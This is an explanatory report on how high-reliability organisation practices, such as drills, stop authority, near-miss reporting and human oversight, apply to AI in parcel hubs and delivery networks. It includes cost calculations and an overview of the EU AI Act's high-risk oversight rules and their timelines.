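A logistics company that digitises its last paper processes can still keep its staff able to work without the software, much as nuclear plants send spare crews to a simulator. But it has to pay for this every year, and most of its outages harm nobody. Practices that make sense for a reactor may cost too much for a parcel hub or depend on conditions it lacks.

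In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2018) drew three lessons for AI from the HRO studies. Developers should build systems in which people and AI together work as an HRO. Nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation can't achieve high reliability. The AI should also monitor the organisation for threats such as complacency, with the power to halt operations when it detects one. He argues for these lessons in a short note and doesn't test them.

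### Building people and AI into an HRO

Dietterich's design requirements roughly follow the five HRO principles. An AI system should check its own behaviour, the staff's behaviour and its surroundings for anomalies and near misses. It should combine several different models, in case one contains a serious error. People should be able to understand the system's structure and predict what it will do. It should also help them improvise when plans fail, and pass each problem to whoever has the right expertise.

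Combining models is the easiest of these practices to apply, since F-Secure already does something similar with its two detection engines. But in the hub with the drifting scale, three planning models that all used the scale's weights would overload the same trailer. A second model that used weights from the product catalogue would be more useful, even if less accurate, because a growing gap between the two models' results would draw attention to the scale.

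Dietterich also recommends limiting how badly things can go, even if a model is wrong. For example, one trailer plan might leave no parcels behind on 95 nights out of 100 but leave 4,000 on each of the other five, an average of 200 a night. Another might leave 250 behind every night. A hub that handles clothes might reasonably prefer the first plan for its lower average, while one that handles medicines might prefer the second because no single night is disastrous.

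His requirements can also conflict. He wants software to replan in real time rather than follow fixed policies, but frequent replanning makes its behaviour harder for people to predict. A hub could limit the conflict by letting the software replan freely until an hour before a trailer leaves, and then requiring human approval for further changes.

Passing problems to the right expert is difficult where staff change quickly. Many of the Shanghai couriers worked only briefly, so software's records of who was good at what would often describe people who had left. A hub would do better to send problems to a role, such as the shift's routing lead, and make sure that someone trained always fills it.

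### Where should companies not use AI?

Dietterich illustrates his warning about deployment with face recognition. Police in South Wales used it at 15 public events to catch 234 people with outstanding warrants, but it also produced 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of its alarms were wrong. He thinks a police force could handle this safely if staff checked every alarm and looked for patterns in the errors. An officer wearing a camera with the same software couldn't make those checks while confronting someone she believed to be armed.

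Similarly, logistics software might warn that a lorry is too tall for a bridge on its route. Even if most of these warnings are false, a planner can still check the bridge's height before the lorry leaves. A driver who gets the same warning on a fast road has only seconds to decide whether to brake, and braking for a false alarm could cause a crash. A company could therefore use this software in the office but not in the cab.

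Dietterich's conclusion urges people to deploy AI only in organisations that maintain high reliability. Taken literally, this would rule out most AI in logistics, because few hubs could meet the standards of a high-reliability organisation (HRO). His abstract applies the requirement to high-risk uses, and this narrower version is more sensible. An organisation that can catch a wrong trailer plan before it does much harm doesn't need to meet HRO standards.

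Rodríguez Arias and colleagues offer a way to put a number on this judgement. Alongside their score for lost knowledge, they calculate how much a company's resilience would suffer if it automated a job:

risk = 0.35 × recovery + 0.35 × novel threats + 0.30 × dependence

This score uses the same scale and 0.70 threshold as the other score, and higher values are worse. Recovery covers whether people could do the job by hand and how long the company could manage without the system. The next term covers how well the system detects unfamiliar threats and how often it needs a person. Dependence counts the other automated systems that rely on this one.

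The questions are useful, but the threshold is too lenient for a hub to copy. In one example from Rodríguez Arias and colleagues, a loan-approval job with no manual fallback scores about 0.61, so a company could pass this part of the test without one. They also assume that the risk falls by 0.02 a year as AI becomes more reliable, whereas Bainbridge's argument about lost practice suggests that it rises. They do expect manual fallbacks to weaken as a company automates more of a process. A hub could instead make a manual fallback a separate requirement that good scores elsewhere can't offset.

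### Should AI monitor the staff?

In his remaining and most ambitious lesson, Dietterich expects that AI will eventually be able to detect over-confidence, reduced attention, complacency and even hubris in a team. In a fuller version of the note, *Robust human organizations* (2019), on the website AIhub, he compares the AI's power to halt operations with that of every HRO member.

People may start to rely on the monitoring system, as they do on other automation. Suppose a supervisor fails to check the trailer plans properly on 10 nights out of 100, and a monitoring system detects 80% of these lapses in time for her to correct them. Two lapses then go unnoticed instead of 10. If she pays less attention because she expects a warning, she would have to lapse on 50 nights before 10 went unnoticed again. In general, the break-even number of lapses is the original number divided by the share the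 system misses. A system that detected only 30% would do net harm if she lapsed on more than about 14 nights.

The actual detection rate could easily be low. Software can detect that a supervisor has closed her eyes or approved forty plans in a minute. It would have more trouble detecting that she has opened every display without taking in what it shows, as some participants did in the life-support experiments. A monitoring system can also fail silently, as FirstEnergy's alarms did, and a supervisor could take the absence of warnings as proof that she was paying attention.

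False alarms are another problem, as Dietterich's own example of face recognition shows. If staff lapse in one hour out of every 100, and the system detects 80% of lapses but wrongly reports one in 2% of the other hours, it will halt the hub about 28 times in 1,000 hours, about 20 of them by mistake. A sailor who stops flights by mistake can explain what he saw, and his superiors can judge whether it was reasonable. Staff would find it harder to question a complacency score, and might soon look for ways to avoid triggering the system.

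A hub could get most of the benefit with less intrusion by planting faults in some plans and measuring how many the supervisor catches, instead of trying to guess her state of mind. If she misses several, the software could send the next few plans to a second person for review while the belt keeps running. The software should halt a machine on its own only if there is immediate physical danger, such as a person in a robot's path, and halting is safe.

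### How do the conditions differ?

How well other HRO practices suit logistics depends on how closely its conditions resemble those in which the practices developed. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) describes HROs as working where accidents are unlikely but often severe. In most of logistics, by contrast, errors are frequent and minor.

| Condition | Classic HRO | Parcel hub or delivery network |
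|---|---|---|
| Harm from one error | Possibly many deaths | Usually a late or lost parcel, but vehicles, machinery and medicines can cause serious harm |
| Time to react | Often seconds or minutes | Minutes or hours for most plans, seconds for moving vehicles and robots |
| Licensing and turnover | Long training and formal qualification for critical jobs | Few licensed jobs apart from driving and operating forklifts, and often high turnover |
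| Slack | Spare crews and equipment | Little spare capacity, because customers won't readily pay for it |
| Firms involved | Usually one main operator | Retailers, carriers, contractors and software suppliers |
| Technology | Well understood and slow to change | Models whose behaviour can change with each update |

HROs have to avoid trial and error, but a logistics hub can and should use it for ordinary parcels, where mistakes do little harm. This makes it easier for the hub to learn which practices work. A nuclear plant can't find out whether a practice prevents accidents by trying it for a month, because it would expect no accidents in that time anyway. A hub that sorts 40,000 parcels a night and misroutes one in 2,000 has about 20 errors a night to study, so it can try a new check on alternate nights and compare the error counts.

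Turnover is a more serious obstacle. Aircraft carrier crews cope with it partly because new sailors arrive with naval training and learn from the rest of the crew. A loader who stays eight months may leave before seeing a serious outage. A hub therefore has to make practices that depend on experience simple enough to teach in the first week, or keep a small group of permanent staff who know them well.

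Dividing work between firms makes it harder to share information and authority. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) attributes part of HROs' success to combining decentralised decisions with a shared culture and goals. A retailer, a delivery contractor and a software supplier can't be expected to share a culture, and their goals partly conflict. But they can agree in a contract who may stop work, who must report a fault and who pays for the delay.

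Classic HROs offer the least guidance on frequent updates. Staff may have learned over months that the cameras misread wet labels, and an update can make this knowledge useless overnight and also introduce new errors. A hub should therefore tell staff what has changed, try each new model on some parcels first, and keep the old version ready.

Such a trial has to last long enough to distinguish a higher error rate from bad luck. If the hub gives a tenth of its parcels to the new model, it would expect two misrouted parcels a night at the old error rate and four if the rate had doubled. Four errors in one night could easily be bad luck. Over ten nights the expected totals are 20 and 40, and a total of 40 would be very unlikely if the error rate had not changed and errors occurred independently. Two swapped postcode districts would be noticed much sooner if someone checked where the misrouted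 parcels went.

### Stopping, reporting and checking

The authority to stop work carries over best, because it causes little disruption until someone uses it. If a loader stops the belt, her manager should credit the lost minutes to her quota. A hub can also limit the disruption by letting her hold one trailer or one lane while the rest keep moving. Delivery contractors need similar protection in writing.

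The authority to intervene should cover the planning software as well as the conveyor belt, so that a night supervisor can block a flooded hub in the planner without waiting for the supplier's help desk to open.

Near-miss reports are also useful, but a hub can't respond to each one as an aircraft carrier's crew responds to a lost tool. At 20 misrouted parcels a night, it would have about 7,300 cases a year. Spending half an hour on each would take 3,650 hours, roughly two full-time jobs, and most cases would be smudged labels. The hub should count routine errors automatically and investigate clusters, new kinds of error, and anything that could have hurt someone. It should also record errors that staff corrected before they caused a delay, such as a packer's repeated switch to a larger box.

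People will report problems only if reporting is quick and safe for them. A button on the handheld scanner and a short reply about what the hub found would probably encourage more reporting than a long form. As with Edmondson's nurses, more reports may be a good sign, so managers shouldn't set a target for reducing them.

Overlapping checks are harder to transfer. Aircraft carrier crews have a second person watch every landing, but doing the same for every trailer plan would cost too much and might achieve little if both people looked at the same screen. The hub needs fewer checks, each relying on different evidence. It could weigh a random sample of trailers at the weighbridge, compare a few addresses on each trailer with its destination, and assign a second person only to dangerous goods or other loads where one error could cause injury.

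### What is a drill worth?

Drills take time from ordinary work, so their value depends on how much disruption an outage causes. For example, a hypothetical hub receives 1,000 parcels an hour, and its automation can process 1,200. When the automation stops, staff can sort 250 an hour by hand, or 400 if they have practised. The backlog therefore grows by 750 parcels an hour without practice, or 600 with it. After the outage, the hub can clear only 200 parcels of the backlog an hour, because the machines must also process new arrivals.

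| After a six-hour outage | Without drills | With drills |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels waiting | 6 × (1,000 − 250) = 4,500 | 6 × (1,000 − 400) = 3,600 |
| Hours to clear them | 4,500 / 200 = 22.5 | 3,600 / 200 = 18 |

Drills leave 900 fewer parcels waiting per outage. If each waiting parcel costs the hub 5 euros and the hub has three such outages a year, drills save 900 × 5 × 3 = 13,500 euros a year.

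That modest budget would pay for about eleven extra hours of practice each if sixty people earn 20 euros an hour. Practising hand sorting for one hour at full volume would leave 600 to 750 parcels waiting, at a cost of 3,000 to 3,750 euros, so four such drills a year would use up most or all of the saving. The hub should practise when no more than 250 parcels an hour are arriving, because even unpractised staff can keep up at that rate.

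Turnover reduces the benefit further. If only half the people on shift have practised and the hub can therefore sort 325 parcels an hour, the saving falls to 6,750 euros. A ten-minute exercise in each newcomer's first week might then be better than one large drill a year.

The calculation also leaves out the length of delays, charging the same 5 euros for a parcel however long it waits. The backlog rises and falls at steady rates, so the total waiting time is half the peak multiplied by the time from the start of the outage until the backlog clears. The total is 64,125 parcel-hours without drills and 43,200 with them. Drills cut the peak by a fifth but the total waiting time by about a third, so they are worth more to a hub whose customers mind long delays more than short ones.

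Drills may also not be the best way to spend the money. If the hub could raise the capacity of its machines from 1,200 to 1,400 parcels an hour, it would need 11.25 hours instead of 22.5 to clear the backlog that builds up when staff haven't been drilled. But faster machines are no use during the outage and won't help staff recognise which functions have failed.

Reserve staff are harder to justify. If extra people could sort another 200 parcels an hour by hand, they would keep 3,600 parcels from waiting over three six-hour outages, which is worth 18,000 euros a year. This is less than the hub would pay one full-time worker at the same hourly wage, and one person couldn't sort 200 parcels an hour for six hours. An ordinary hub should therefore train office staff to help, or share an on-call group with neighbouring hubs, as long as a regional outage wouldn't leave them all needing the group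 at once.

#### If the parcels contain medicines

If every parcel contained medicine and each one left waiting cost an average of 100 euros in urgent replacements and spoiled goods, the same drills would save 270,000 euros a year, and the reserve staff 360,000. A hub could then afford regular practice and several people whose main job is to be available. It would also have good reason to buy a second sorting line, because even practised staff leave 3,600 parcels waiting in each outage. Those delays would cost 1.08 million euros a year, compared with 54,000 for ordinary parcels.

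The length of the delay can matter more than the number of parcels. If staff sort parcels in the order they arrive, the longest wait is 4.5 hours without drills and 3.6 hours with them. If the packaging can keep a medicine cold for only four hours longer than planned, nearly 3,200 parcels in each outage would exceed that limit without drills, and none would with them. A small improvement in hand sorting can therefore prevent a large loss if it keeps the delay below a fixed limit.

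Most hubs carry medicines among other parcels. If medicines make up 100 of the 1,000 parcels an hour, even unpractised staff could sort all of them first. But if staff can't tell which parcels contain medicine, about 450 of the 4,500 parcels waiting at the end of the outage will be medicines. A coloured label could prevent more medicine delays than faster hand sorting, and staff should then use the drill to practise finding and separating the labelled parcels.

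Money is also a poor measure of some of these errors. A patient may be able to wait a day for one medicine but not for another, and an average cost of 100 euros doesn't show this difference. For the most urgent medicines, a hub should adopt more HRO practices. Two people should check the destination, any worker should be able to hold the load, and the hub should stop accepting these medicines when it can't deliver them in time. Drills can't replace refrigeration, which needs backup power and a second place to store the goods.

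### What does EU law require?

Companies in the European Union will have to adopt some of these practices for certain systems. The AI Act of 2024 sets duties for AI according to the risk it poses, and its rules on human oversight, in *Article 14*, apply only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk.

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly and "remain aware" of automation bias. They must also be able to ignore or reverse the output and stop the system in a safe state. The rule that two people must separately confirm a result applies only to remote biometric identification, with exceptions.

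*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of the Act's explicit mention of this bias. The tests on Skitka's students and the AI-trained doctors suggest that awareness of the bias is a weak safeguard. A provider could satisfy the Act's wording with an on-screen warning, but practice with real failures would be more likely to change how people check the system.

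The division of duties between provider and employer makes this harder. The provider can design a clear display and a stop button, but the employer decides how many plans a supervisor has to review and whether she loses her bonus for stopping the belt. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that organisations using high-risk systems must make sure the people who oversee those systems are competent. But a competent supervisor can still miss errors if she has only seconds for each decision.

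#### Which logistics systems are covered?

The Act applies to logistics mostly through its rules on employment, which cover AI that allocates tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits, or that monitors and evaluates their performance. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this includes software that rates workers on deliveries per hour or withholds delivery slots from people who respond slowly. Software that assigns work to whoever holds a forklift permit or is nearest to the address is generally not covered.

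The European Commission's *Employment* page also describes a shift scheduler at a retail or logistics company, which is high-risk because it ranks workers by measures such as punctuality and how often they decline shifts. A system that detects labelling mistakes and parcels that stray from their route is not high-risk if it informs only the employee responsible for correcting them. Tips about busy areas are also not high-risk if couriers can ignore them without penalty.

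Under these distinctions, warehouse staffing software like Amazon's is probably not high-risk if it moves workers between areas using only headcounts and permits. If it also judged physical suitability by age or build, to address one manager's complaint, the rules would probably cover it because it would be using personal characteristics. The rules could also cover Dietterich's idea of passing problems to the right expert, if the software chose people by their past performance.

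A system that monitors staff for complacency might be covered too. The draft guidelines exclude monitoring used only for safety or to protect property, and some systems that alert only the worker concerned. If the hub also used the results in appraisals, the safety exclusion would no longer apply. Trying to detect hubris from someone's face or voice could be illegal. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the Act already bans emotion recognition at work, with limited exceptions.

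Software that plans trailers, forecasts demand or sorts parcels is generally outside these employment rules, even if its errors are expensive. It also doesn't resemble the Act's high-risk systems for critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page includes AI that adjusts traffic lights, but excludes software that only analyses traffic flow. The Act may therefore require human oversight of software that assigns loaders' shifts but not of software that could overload their trailers.

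Warehouse robots might fall under a separate route for products already covered by EU safety law. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), this route includes machinery, and software can count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, even if its maker sells it as an efficiency tool. That summary predates the final changes to the Act, so a company with robots should check the current text.

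The Commission's draft guidelines state that providers can't avoid the high-risk classification simply by requiring human involvement, so adding a supervisor's approval isn't enough. This fits the evidence that a person who only approves finished work may catch few of its errors. The examples in the final guidelines may differ.

#### When do the duties begin?

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for employment and the other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists machinery among these products.

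Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. Providers that follow official standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the other standards are late again.

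Systems already in use may stay exempt for longer. According to Legal 500, the Act covers a high-risk system introduced before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, though separate rules apply to public authorities. A hub that installs a shift scheduler in November 2027 could therefore keep using it without these oversight duties. AI suppliers update their models often, so the hub would need to check whether each update counts as a significant change.
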